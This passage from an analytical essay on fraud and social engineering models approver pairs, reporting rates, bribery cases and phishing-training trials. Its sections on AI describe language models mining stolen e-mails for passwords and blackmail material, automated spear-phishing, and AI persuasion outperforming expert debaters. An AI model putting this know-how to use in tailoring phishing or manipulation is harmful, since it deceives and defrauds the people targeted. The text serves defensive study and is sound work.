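The arithmetic for pairs depends heavily on the two partners judging independently. But partners often read the same forged e-mail, have had the same training and trust the same finance director. If an approver sees that her partner has already said yes, she may take that as evidence that the request is genuine.

Let *q* be the chance that the second partner falls for a request that has already deceived the first. The thief's chance against 50 pairs becomes

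1 − (1 − *sq*)⁵⁰.

With independent partners, *q* is 3 per cent, the same as *s*, which gives the 4.4 per cent above. The thief's chance of success rises to 26.0 per cent if *q* is 20 per cent, and to 53.0 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent. If the second partner always makes the same mistake as the first, each pair protects the company no better than one person would, and the thief's chance is 78.2 per cent. That is about the same as if the company had kept single approval and halved *s* by training.

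If all hundred approvers are so alike that a forged request deceives either all of them or none, the thief succeeds with it 3 per cent of the time, whether the company requires one approval or two. Under single approval, this is much better for the company than independent mistakes, because the thief needs a new lie for each new chance instead of trying the same one on a hundred people. A company that requires two approvals is worst off when the partners in a pair resemble each other more than they resemble everyone else, for example because they share an office and a manager.

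The company can pair approvers from different departments and hide each one's decision until the other has decided. Giving them different evidence helps more. If one reads the request and the other phones the supplier on the number already on file, a forged e-mail can deceive the first without affecting what the second hears. Bribery is harder to deal with, because a bribed approver can vouch for the request to her partner and knows what her partner usually checks.

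### Why most weak links escape attack

Careless people mostly don't lose their money regularly, as they would if attackers always found the weakest link. Florêncio and Herley (2011) asked why in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* In one survey they cite, 20 per cent of users had used a pet's name or a significant date as a password. Yet estimates put the share of users who lost control of an account each year below 5 per cent.

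Their answer is that most online criminals attack a crowd. Such an attacker chooses one method, tries it on *N* people at a total cost of *C*(*N*), and makes a profit of

(1 − *b*) × Σ*s*ᵢ*G*ᵢ − *C*(*N*),

where *s*ᵢ is his chance against person *i*, *G*ᵢ is what he would gain from her, and *b* is the chance that a bank or other service stops the fraud anyway. The sum runs over everyone he attacks, so what matters to him is how careful they are in total. He can't attack only the careless ones, because he finds out who they are by attacking, and has to pay for the failures too. If the average return is too low he gives up the method, and the careless escape along with the careful.

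A user might protect a bank account holding $100 with her dog's name. Florêncio and Herley suppose that 1 per cent of people do this, that a script can find the dog's name for 1 per cent of people, and that it can find the bank username for 1 per cent. The attacker then gets into one account for every million people he tries. If a hundred criminals have the same idea, they all get into the same account, and each gets $1 on average. Users are safer if they are careless in different ways, because no single method then works on enough of them. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* models an attacker who goes after the "weakest target", so that whoever has invested least in protection suffers. Florêncio and Herley's careless users can escape even if they have invested least, as long as there are too few of them for the attack to be profitable.

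A thief who has already chosen his victim looks for the method most likely to work against that person for the money and effort it takes, whatever its average success rate. Florêncio and Herley accept that the weakest-link rule applies to that victim. Their argument is about ordinary internet users, not companies, and they say it leaves out attackers who know their victims, want something other than money, or are after one person in particular.

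The company with a hundred approvers could meet either kind of attacker. A thief who sends the same invoice to 10,000 companies depends on how careful they are overall. If most of them phone their suppliers to check, he may give up, which also protects a company that never phones. But other companies' habits won't protect this company from a thief who picked it for the size of its payments. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that an attacker who puts effort into each victim needs value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. A large company's payments are concentrated in its finance department, and employees often publish their job titles online.

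Herley adds that good targets are hard to find when they are rare. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable, and an attacker must succeed once in every 20 attempts to cover his costs, he needs an observable sign that is 500 times as common among profitable targets as among the rest. Even after decades of research on millions of cases, a positive mammogram is only about 14.5 times as common in women with breast cancer as in women without it. To learn what profitable targets look like, the attacker would first need many examples of them.

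### Waiting for the attacker to choose

Defenders don't know which link is weakest. In *The Iterated Weakest Link*, Böhme and Moore (2010) ask whether defenders should find out by letting some attacks succeed. They model this as a repeated game with 25 possible attacks, where the defender can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker. In each round, the defender chooses which attacks to block. The attacker knows the true costs and uses the cheapest unblocked attack if it is profitable.

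When uncertainty is moderate, a defender who must make all her decisions at the start buys 12 defences, suffers attacks in 2.4 per cent of rounds and earns a return of 31.2 per cent on her security spending. A defender who can add defences later starts with nine. She suffers attacks in 6.1 per cent of rounds, but her return is 52.8 per cent because she spends less on blocking attacks that nobody would have tried. When uncertainty is high, a defender who must decide at the start buys nothing and suffers an attack in every round, while one who can wait starts with seven defences and suffers attacks in 15.7 per cent of rounds.

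Böhme and Moore's real-world example is British payment cards. After banks began to require a PIN instead of a signature, fraud in shops fell, but fraud at foreign cash machines and in purchases made without the physical card rose steeply. The banks had predicted the fall but not how quickly criminals would switch. This is better evidence of displacement than the cryptocurrency kidnappings, because one kind of fraud fell while others rose. Some of the rise might have happened anyway as more people shopped online.

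Waiting makes sense if the defender notices each attack and can afford the loss. In the model, an attack costs the defender $25,000 and the asset is worth $1 million, but the Arup employee sent $25.6 million before anyone detected the fraud. A defender also can't learn from an insider she hasn't caught, and Aldrich Ames spied for nine years. Böhme and Moore note that their model counts only the defender's own losses, so an exchange like Coinbase might choose to wait while its customers bear part of the cost.

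A company could still use the method for small payments by letting approvers handle them alone, investigating each fraud, and adding checks where thieves got through. For large payments, it would need the second approver from the start.

### When tailored attacks become cheap

The argument that most careless people escape depends on the cost of attacking each of them separately. Herley classed spear-phishing as an attack that doesn't scale, because researching two people takes about twice the work of researching one. He wrote that if attacks cost nothing, his objection to the weakest-link rule would disappear and defenders would have to block every path again, though he doubted that costs would ever reach zero.

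In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) argue, as Brantly does, that language models could let attackers tailor attacks to many people at once. They tested this on half a million e-mails that 150 employees of the energy company Enron had sent and received. A language model found more than 600 passwords, and over 95 per cent of the results it returned were correct. An ordinary scanning tool found about half as many and was right less than 70 per cent of the time. A model also discovered, without human help, that an executive was having an affair with another employee, which a criminal could use for blackmail.

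The scanning tool cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest language models cost $60 to $100, or 40 to 67 cents per employee. Carlini and colleagues said that some of their attacks were still too expensive for wide use, but they expected prices to keep falling. They added that unreliable models are good enough for crime. If a tenth of an attacker's attempts fail because the model made something up, he loses only a tenth of his income from them. The experiment started with e-mails that an attacker would first have to steal, and it didn't test whether tailored messages deceive people.

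Cheaper attempts would still change Herley's calculation a great deal. Suppose a successful fraud earns $1,000 and a tailored attempt costs $50. The thief must succeed once in 20 attempts to break even, so he needs a sign that is 500 times as common among good targets as among poor ones. If an attempt costs 50 cents, he needs only one success in 2,000, and a sign five times as common is enough, which is less discriminating than a mammogram.

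Variety would also protect people less. The attacker in the dog's-name example tries one trick on everybody, but an AI system could look for each person's particular weakness, such as her dog's name or an old password. A user who is careless in an unusual way would then be no safer than anyone else. Even using only dogs' names, a system that could find half of the names and half of the usernames would get into 2,500 accounts per million instead of one.

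Varian's model of a defender facing an attacker leads to a similar warning. The outcome depends on each side's ratio of the cost of a unit of effort to the gain from winning. If the attacker's ratio is higher than the defender's, he gives up, and she does just enough to keep him away. If his ratio is lower, he keeps attacking, and she has to make her greatest possible effort. A modest fall in the attacker's costs can therefore greatly change what the defender must do, unless AI lowers her costs too.

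AI would help thieves tell pairs of approvers more convincing lies. In the past, a thief who wrote a good e-mail to one partner might not have had time to prepare a matching phone call for the other. If AI prepares both, *q* rises even when the partners look at different evidence, as long as the thief controls all of it. A call that the second partner makes herself, to a number the company already had, is much harder for him to control.

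The attacker also has to get the money out. Herley noted that banks reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud, so thieves need "money mules", people who receive the stolen money and forward it in a form that banks can't recall. Each mule is useful only once or twice before transactions start to bounce. More convincing messages to approvers don't remove that limit, though the tools used to write them might also help thieves recruit mules.

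## How often people are deceived or persuaded, and how often they report it

The calculations for the hundred approvers relied on an unmeasured assumption that each of them falls for 3 forged requests in 100. Measured rates come mostly from trials in which employers or researchers send people fake messages and count who responds. Journalists and security companies more often quote breach statistics, which don't measure how often people fall for such messages.

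### What breach statistics count

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (DBIR) covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Police forces, forensic firms, insurers and many other organisations contribute cases. Verizon defines a breach as an incident with confirmed disclosure of data to someone unauthorised. If an approver sends a supplier's payment to a thief and no data leaks, the loss does not count as a breach.

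Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) reports that 62 per cent of breaches had a "human element", compared with 60 per cent a year earlier. The full *2026 DBIR* puts that difference within its margin of error. Software flaws became the most common way in for attackers, accounting for 31 per cent of breaches, up from 20 per cent.

The human and software figures aren't shares of a single total, because a breach can begin with a software flaw and continue with a stolen password, and the 31 per cent leaves out breaches that began with an employee's error or misuse of access. In education, the human element was present in 68 per cent of breaches and software flaws started 34 per cent, which adds up to 102 per cent.

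The "human element" category includes breaches in which nobody fooled an employee. DomainTools, a security company, reproduces the breakdown from the 2025 edition. Abuse of credentials such as passwords appeared in 32 per cent of breaches, social engineering, in which an attacker manipulates somebody, in 23 per cent, errors in 14 per cent and contact with malicious software in 7 per cent. These categories overlap, since they add up to 76 per cent and the human element total that year was 60 per cent. An abused password may have come from malware on a laptop, and a typical error is sending a document to the wrong person.

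The category also leaves out employees who do harm on purpose. Verizon now calls it the "non-intentional" human element, and Spitzner (2024), in *Tackling Modern Human Risks in Cybersecurity*, says Verizon first excluded malicious insiders in the 2024 edition. Verizon counts them under privilege misuse, which accounts for just under 4 per cent of breaches. Convenience was a motive in 60 per cent of those cases, as when an employee e-mails company files to a private account to work from home, and money was a motive in a third. Insiders motivated by money therefore account for a little over 1 per cent of recorded breaches, though the true share may be higher because insiders are hard to catch.

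These shares don't measure how easy people are to compromise, because the DBIR counts breaches and not failed attempts. Suppose a company faces 10,000 forged messages and eight attacks on its software in a year. Six of the messages and four of the software attacks lead to breaches. People are then involved in 60 per cent of the company's breaches, even though only 6 in 10,000 attacks on them succeeded, compared with half of the attacks on software.

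The share of breaches that involve people also depends on what else attackers can exploit. If a company's software had no flaws, every remaining breach would involve people, even if they were no easier to deceive than before. The human element was present in 54 per cent of breaches in healthcare and 68 per cent in education, but this isn't evidence that healthcare staff are harder to deceive.

The figures support Verizon's conclusion, on its web page for the report, that hackers are exploiting systems more, but not that they are tricking people less. Phishing started 16 per cent of breaches in both years. Pretexting, in which the attacker invents a story and talks the victim through it, often by phone, stayed at roughly 6 per cent. Credential abuse fell from 22 per cent to 13, or to 16 under Verizon's old categories. Verizon also collected more data in bulk this year from large extortion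 and espionage campaigns, which could have changed these shares.

Attackers have plenty of old software flaws to use. American authorities keep a list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws found on their systems in 2025, down from 38 per cent, and the median repair took 43 days. Brantly's economic argument that safer software will push attackers towards people is weak until organisations fix more of these flaws, and fix them faster.

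### How many people click

Many employers test their staff with harmless phishing messages. Verizon reports a median click rate of 1.4 per cent across 8,395 such campaigns by e-mail. The median was about 2 per cent across campaigns that used phones, including calls and text messages, but Verizon warns that this sample of 35 campaigns is small. At a click rate of 1.4 per cent, the chance that at least one of the hundred approvers clicks is 76 per cent.

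These low rates are for messages that mostly go to everyone, so they are weaker evidence about attacks in which someone talks to the victim. Verizon describes one common method in which attackers sign an employee up for spam until her inbox is unusable. A stranger then contacts her on Microsoft Teams, claims to be from the help desk, and offers to fix the problem if she gives him access to her computer. Filters have no malicious file to catch, and she has little reason to report the spam because she believes the help desk is already dealing with it.

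Verizon's chapter on social engineering gives no reporting rate for any of these campaigns. This is a serious gap, because when an attacker has to try several people, the outcome depends on *d* as much as on *s*.

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) reports the best-known trial of AI-written phishing, now nearly two years old. The trial covered 101 people in four groups. In the control group, which received arbitrary phishing e-mails, 12 per cent clicked the link. The rate was 54 per cent both for e-mails written by human experts and for those from an automated tool that gathered information about each target and wrote the messages with a language model. When a person helped the tool, 56 per cent clicked.

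If the groups were about equal in size, each had about 25 people, so the true rate behind the 54 per cent could be anywhere from about a third to nearly three-quarters. The gap between 12 and 54 per cent is too large to be due to chance, but the trial can't show that the tool was exactly as good as the experts. The control messages were also generic, unlike the rest, so the gap mostly measures the effect of personalisation. The tool's advantage over the experts was that it did the research by itself.

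*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people how suspicious messages looked instead of trying to trick them. One group rated three AI-written messages and another rated three real phishing messages from an industry archive, with two harmless e-mails mixed into each set. The researchers did not send the AI's messages to the people it had profiled, because of "substantial ethical concerns". That is a good reason, but such restraint slows the collection of evidence on what people actually do.

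Personalisation may also discourage reporting, though this is a conjecture. Someone who receives a crude forgery recognises it and may report it. If the message mentions her real project and manager, she may think it merely odd and not report it. Personalisation could therefore help the attacker by both raising *s* and lowering *d*.

So far this hasn't shown up in the number of breaches. Anthropic gave Verizon data on 793 people or groups that it had caught misusing its Claude models for cyberattacks. Phishing made up 44 per cent of the break-in methods they sought help with. Yet phishing's share of actual breaches has barely moved in several years. Verizon suggests that AI may make inexperienced criminals more fluent, but not enough to fool more people. Mail filters could also have improved at the same pace. Verizon's cases end in October 2025 and leave out fraud against private individuals,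 so there could have been a rise since then or in that kind of fraud.

### From a click to a compromise

In most of these attacks, a click does little by itself, because the victim usually still has to type a password, approve a login or run a program. Suppose 54 per cent of people click, a third of those type their passwords, and passkeys or other checks stop nine in ten of the stolen passwords from working. The attacker then gets into 1.8 per cent of accounts. These proportions are invented, but at Cloudflare, security keys stopped all of the stolen passwords from working.

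Some attacks require more than a click from the start. In a recent one, which Verizon calls ClickFix, a web page imitates the test for proving that a visitor is human, then shows instructions to open a command window and paste in a line of text that downloads malware. ClickFix made up about 2.7 per cent of the attacks that browser security tools blocked.

An approver who believes a fraudulent payment request can lose the company's money without clicking a link. About 3 per cent of the attacks that mail filters blocked were requests of the kind the thief in the running case would send, such as a change of bank account before a transfer, sometimes in a reply to a real correspondence. The approver's click rate in training exercises would be a poor guide to her *s* for such a request, and whether she phones the supplier would be a better one.

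### Bribing support staff at Coinbase

Trials with fake messages measure how often people are deceived, but no comparable trial seems to exist for bribery. The evidence on bribery has to come from published cases, which include only the bribes that someone discovered.

Criminals bribed overseas support agents to copy Coinbase's customer records, according to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025). A lawsuit on behalf of customers accused the contractor TaskUs of failing to protect the data, but TaskUs told Fortune the claims were without merit. The agents reportedly earned less than $5,000 a year, according to Molly White, a cryptocurrency newsletter writer. A criminal buyer offered $1,000 a day for a FedEx employee, and at that rate one of the Coinbase agents could have made a year's pay in a week.

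The case shows that an attacker can buy access if he doesn't mind who sells it, but not how likely a given agent was to accept. Nobody has published how many agents the criminals approached or how many refused. A source told Fortune that the criminals had also targeted other outsourcing firms, in some cases successfully, which suggests that they tried many targets.

It is also unclear how quickly anyone noticed. Coinbase's own monitoring detected improper access, but White reports that outside researchers had been warning for months about victims whose scammers seemed to have private Coinbase data. The researcher known as ZachXBT complained in February 2025 that users were losing tens of millions of dollars a month. Coinbase publicly disclosed the breach in May. An agent who refused a bribe in the autumn and reported it might have saved customers a lot of money, if the company had acted on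 the report.

Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million ransom and instead offered the same sum for information leading to arrests and convictions (Roberts, 2025). The reward came too late to protect the records, but a reward like this gives accomplices a reason to betray one another, so it could make anyone planning another bribe more likely to be exposed.

Verizon also gives a rough indication of how many employees might be open to blackmail. A company that monitors almost 270,000 work computers found that about one employee in 500 had opened highly compromising material on them, such as extremist or exploitative content. At that rate, a company with a hundred approvers most likely has none who have done so. The figure doesn't measure how often employees are successfully coerced.

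### Persuasion by AI

Bribery appeals to people's interests, but an attacker could also try to change their beliefs. The experiments on persuasion are much larger. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

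To find good human persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited roughly the top tenth. They also hired 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, let them choose the topics, and paid them for about eight hours of research each. Top performers could win up to £1,000. The table shows how much each group changed opinions compared with the control group, and how much more the AI changed them, both in points on the 100-point scale.

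| Persuaders | Number | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters' coaching was about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used more facts, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance. No individual persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

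The AI's advantage disappeared when Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and taken a minute and a half over each, while the unrestricted AI had written 294 words in under a second. Under the limits, the AI did as well as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7 either way. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of such claims correlated closely with the effect on opinions.

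An AI system impersonating a finance director on the phone has to speak at a human pace, so it may not have this advantage there. Hackenburg and colleagues tested only text. In their study, the total number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly couldn't tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up. Someone who doesn't notice a false claim won't report it, so *d* for this kind of influence may be very low.

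### How far a changed opinion is from betrayal

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, participants talked about donating with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, or they talked with an AI about an unrelated subject. Compared with the unrelated conversations, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

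That is real money, but donating it was an easy decision. Participants had only just received the pound, the charity is well known, and nobody would be angry with them for giving. An approver who knowingly sends a supplier's payment to a thief could lose her job and go to prison. She would also have to break a rule she has followed for years and hide it from her coworkers. An experiment that moves the average donation by a fifth of a pound can't show how many people would do that, and Hackenburg and colleagues call the stakes low.

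The researchers cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, so a system that is good at changing opinions may be no better than average at changing behaviour. In September 2026, they contacted participants again, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect could no longer be detected. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new £1 donation.

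An attacker who wants one approval today doesn't care what his victim will think in ten months. He also has little use for changing her views on policy, since a forged invoice works by fitting what she already believes. An attacker would need lasting influence if he wanted an insider to work for him willingly, as Montes did for Cuba. A single 14-minute chat looks inadequate for that. Months of daily conversation might do more, and Hackenburg and colleagues list this among the things researchers should test next.

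About a quarter of the espionage incidents in Verizon's data involved social engineering, and the attackers typically built rapport with their targets over a long period. For example, an attacker may pretend to recruit for another employer to get the target to talk about her current one. AI could make this patient approach easier. The persuasion trials so far have measured single meetings between strangers, where patience would help least.

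### Success before exposure

The trials give rough values for *s*. How much an attacker can do with them depends on *d*. Suppose the thief tries the approvers one at a time. Each attempt works with probability *s*. If it fails, the approver reports it with probability *d* and the company stops him. If it fails and she says nothing, he moves on to somebody else and is back where he started. His chance *P* of succeeding before anyone exposes him is therefore

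*P* = *s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *d*)*P*,

which rearranges to

*P* = *s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*d*).

With *s* at 3 per cent and *d* at 10 per cent, the attacker succeeds 24 per cent of the time. Either doubling *d* to 20 per cent or halving *s* cuts his chance to 13 per cent. The company can choose whichever is cheaper, and getting twice as many people to press the report button may well be easier than making everyone half as likely to be fooled.

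The same measure achieves much less at a success rate of 54 per cent. Doubling *d* from 10 to 20 per cent only lowers the thief's chance of eventually succeeding from 92 to 85 per cent, because he usually gets what he wants on the first or second attempt, before there are many failures to report.

| Success rate *s* | *d* = 1% | *d* = 10% | *d* = 20% | *d* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 59% | 12% | 7% | 3% |
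| 3% | 76% | 24% | 13% | 6% |
| 12% | 93% | 58% | 41% | 21% |
| 54% | 99% | 92% | 85% | 70% |

The rates of 1.4, 12 and 54 per cent are click rates from the phishing trials, so using them for *s* treats every click as a compromise. If only one click in ten leads to a compromise, 54 per cent becomes 5.4, and the thief's chance of success at a *d* of 10 per cent drops from 92 per cent to 36. A company can therefore gain more by making clicks harmless than by doubling its reporting rate, at least against attacks that need a click.

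The left-hand column is worrying because when hardly anybody reports failed attempts, even a thief who fools only 3 people in 100 will probably succeed. Personalised messages could push a company towards that column. Suppose, using invented figures, that they cause two small changes, raising *s* from 3 per cent to 4 and lowering *d* from 10 per cent to 8. The thief's chance of success then rises from 24 per cent to 34.

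The formula assumes that *s* and *d* are the same for every attempt and that one attempt doesn't affect the next. In practice the thief learns from his failures, and an approver who has heard about a strange request becomes harder to fool. The formula also assumes that a report stops the thief at once, and that a person he has deceived never realises it in time. If the company discovers and reverses half of the successful frauds, his chance of success falls from 24 per cent to 12.

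The most important assumption is that the attacker tries approvers one at a time. If he sends all hundred requests at once, roughly as the attackers did at Cloudflare, no report can arrive early enough to prevent the later attempts, and he still deceives at least one approver 95 per cent of the time. But so many failed attempts make a report almost certain. With *d* at 10 per cent, the chance that none of the hundred approvers reports him is about 1 in 27,000. He would get his approval and the company would know about the attack, so the outcome would depend on whether it could hold the payment.

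How much an attacker is harmed by being exposed depends on what he wants. Someone stealing a payment needs secrecy only until the bank can no longer recover the money. Extortionists need it until they have copied the data, and then they announce themselves, as the Coinbase criminals did. A propagandist may not need it at all, because readers who find the message unconvincing have nothing to report.

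A spy has the hardest task. With a 2 per cent risk of exposure each month, he has about an 11 per cent chance of lasting nine years, as Ames did. He also can't approach a hundred people to find one who agrees, since a single report would put the organisation on guard against him. He needs to recruit a particular person, with a high *s* on the first approach and a low *d* if she refuses. The phishing and persuasion trials don't show that anyone can do this.

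A criminal who will take any company's money is much more likely to succeed, because if one company exposes him, he can try another. With a 24 per cent chance at each, he has a 93 per cent chance of succeeding against at least one of ten companies, unless the first to catch him warns the rest.

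## Whether training makes people harder to deceive, and what it costs

Most companies try to lower the success rate *s* by training their staff. In embedded training, an employee who falls for one of the company's test messages sees a page explaining the mistake. Two large trials compared employees who saw these pages with randomly chosen colleagues who didn't. Training made employees slightly easier to fool in one trial and slightly harder in the other.

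### Trials in two large workplaces

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,733 employees of a large company for 15 months. The company sent each employee eight simulated phishing e-mails at random times. Half the employees saw a training page whenever they entered a password or activated a malicious attachment. That half clicked on 3,593 of the e-mails they received (about 6.1 per cent), while the other half clicked on 3,087 (about 5.2 per cent). In the trained half, 801 people clicked more than once, compared with 647 in the other half.

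Nobody had to read the training page. In a questionnaire after the trial, 43 per cent of those who remembered the page agreed that seeing it made them feel safe, and 40 per cent agreed that the company was protecting them from bad e-mails. Some may have thought the company had intercepted a real attack. This explanation is tentative because only 151 of the 1,000 people who received the questionnaire completed it.

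*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports an eight-month trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, an American healthcare organisation. Employees in the control group saw only an error page when they clicked a link in a simulated phishing email. Four other groups saw either a page of advice or an interactive exercise, and this training was either general or about the email that had just fooled them. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. After adjustment for differences between emails and months, a trained employee was 9.5 per cent less likely to click.

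The choice of message affected click rates far more than the training did, so an attacker can gain more from a more convincing message than the company gains from training. Only 1.8 per cent of recipients clicked on a notice that their Outlook account was suspended, but 30.8 per cent clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. Training barely helped against the vacation message, since 31 per cent of the control group clicked on it and so did 30 to 32 per cent of each trained group.

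In the company with a hundred approvers, a 9.5 per cent reduction would lower *s* from 3 per cent to 2.7. If one approval is enough and the thief tries all of them, his chance of success would fall from 95.2 per cent to 93.6.

UC San Diego Health also requires an annual security course, most of it about deception. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently employees had completed the course and how often they clicked. Employees who had finished it in the past month did no better than those who were overdue to repeat it.

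### Why earlier studies were more favourable

Much of the earlier evidence for training came from laboratory studies, in which volunteers had agreed to spend time on it. In one study, they spent 15 minutes. At UC San Diego Health, more than half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24 per cent.

Many workplace studies also had no untrained group. They counted clicks over several months and credited the training if clicks fell, but clicks also fall if the later messages are less convincing. When one message fools 2 per cent of people and another fools 31 per cent, a change of message can easily look like an effect of the training.

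Interactive training may work better than a page of advice. Employees who finished an interactive exercise were later 19 per cent less likely to click a phishing link than those who opened one and didn't finish. The exercise may have taught them something, or more careful people may have been the ones who finished. Ho and colleagues favour the first explanation because people who finished the page of advice showed no such benefit. But finishing the page took only a click at the bottom, while finishing the exercise required an answer to every question, so the exercise may have selected more strongly for careful people.

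Lain and other colleagues tested the components of phishing training in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024). Ho and colleagues report that the study found a small benefit, but that training pages worked no better than e-mails warning of consequences for failing future tests. The benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists.

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large study, analysed 17 campaigns sent to 19,341 university employees between 2016 and 2020. People who had clicked on one message clicked on the next 20.0 per cent of the time, compared with 9.3 per cent for those who hadn't. Some people are more likely to click on anything, so the researchers tried to separate that tendency from the effect of the previous click and the lesson that followed it. They estimated that effect at between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage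 points, and concluded that most repeat clicking reflects lasting differences between employees. The lower estimate supports this conclusion better than the higher one, which is about two-thirds of the original 10.7-point gap.

Training pages that used emotion or rules of thumb, or that encouraged reporting, largely removed the effect. Pages that marked the warning signs in the e-mail made it slightly worse. But each campaign had its own page, so with only 17 campaigns it is hard to tell whether the page or the e-mail made the difference. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study also can't show what they would have done without one.

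### Employees as an alarm

The trial by Lain and colleagues produced a better result for the exposure rate *d*. The company gave employees a button for reporting suspicious mail, and they reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated messages (9.4 per cent). Office workers who used computers for varied tasks reported 22 per cent. If *s* is 3 per cent, a thief who tries approvers one at a time would succeed 25 per cent of the time at the lower reporting rate and 12 per cent at the higher.

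About a tenth of the reports arrived within 5 minutes of the message, and 30 to 40 per cent within half an hour. If a hundred approvers all received a message and reported it as often as those office workers, the company could expect about 22 reports, two of them in the first 5 minutes. An approver who acts immediately could still send the money before those two reports arrive. The e-mails in the trial also imitated mass phishing, and employees may be slower to report a message written for one person.

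Employees did not tire of reporting over the 15 months. Those who received confirmation that they had caught a phishing message went on to report more than those who did not. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of confirmation, because the second group included people who had reported only legitimate mail and so could not have received it.

Employees' reports were correct 68 per cent of the time, or 79 per cent if reports of spam count as correct. Software checked them first, which left the security staff with about three cases every two days, so a mistaken report did the company little harm. The sender of a legitimate message still got an answer if the employee who reported it also dealt with it as usual.

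### Discrimination and caution

Phishing tests measure how many fraudulent messages people accept, but usually not how many legitimate ones they reject. They therefore can't distinguish an employee who has learned to recognise forgeries from one who has stopped answering email.

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how suspicious a person is from how well she can tell true messages from false ones. The theory assumes that every message seems true to some degree and that a person accepts those above a certain threshold. True messages seem more convincing on average, but some false ones seem more convincing than some true ones. If she raises her threshold, she rejects more of both. She can reject more false messages without rejecting more true ones only if she gets better at telling them apart.

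If she accepts a share *h* of true messages and a share *f* of false ones, a common measure of her discrimination is

*z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *z* converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The table shows an employee before training and after two different courses, using invented figures.

| Employee | True messages accepted | False messages accepted | Discrimination |
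|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 2.5 |
| After a course that adds caution | 80 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 2.5 |
| After a course that adds discrimination | 95 of 100 | 5 of 100 | 3.3 |

Both courses would produce the same score on a phishing test. But suppose the company receives 200 genuine and four forged requests to change bank details each year. The course that adds caution would lead staff to refuse 30 more genuine requests and accept 0.6 fewer forged ones, which is 50 genuine requests refused for each fraud prevented. That may be worthwhile if a fraud costs a million dollars and a refusal only means that the supplier has to telephone. The same ratio would be bad for a manager deciding whether to listen to warnings from her own staff.

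Whether people need more caution depends on the kind of message. *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026) asked participants to sort workplace e-mails into legitimate and phishing. In most subject areas they were more accurate on the legitimate ones, so they erred towards trust. People make the opposite error with news. Pfänder and Altay's *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) combined studies with 194,438 participants from 40 countries and found that people were better at rating false news as false than true news as true. The Templeton Foundation's *Gullibility's Mirror Image* describes a similar argument by the researcher Gawronski and his colleagues that bias more often makes people doubt truths than believe falsehoods. Extra caution would therefore reduce the more common error with workplace e-mail, but it would make people doubt even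 more true news.

### Inoculation against misinformation

Psychological inoculation is training against manipulation in news and propaganda. Like a vaccine, it exposes people to a weak dose so that they can resist a stronger one later. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players try to gain followers by spreading misinformation, and learn six techniques for doing so, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories.

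Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, tested five short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and false dichotomies. In six randomised studies with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632, the videos helped people recognise the techniques. They also helped people tell trustworthy content from untrustworthy and make better decisions about what to share.

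Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five earlier studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*. When the true and false headlines were comparable, the games made players more likely to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. For example, *Good News about Bad News* had reported an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on players' judgements of reliability. In the reanalysis of that experiment, discrimination improved by only 0.09, which could have been chance, while the shift towards doubt was 0.47.

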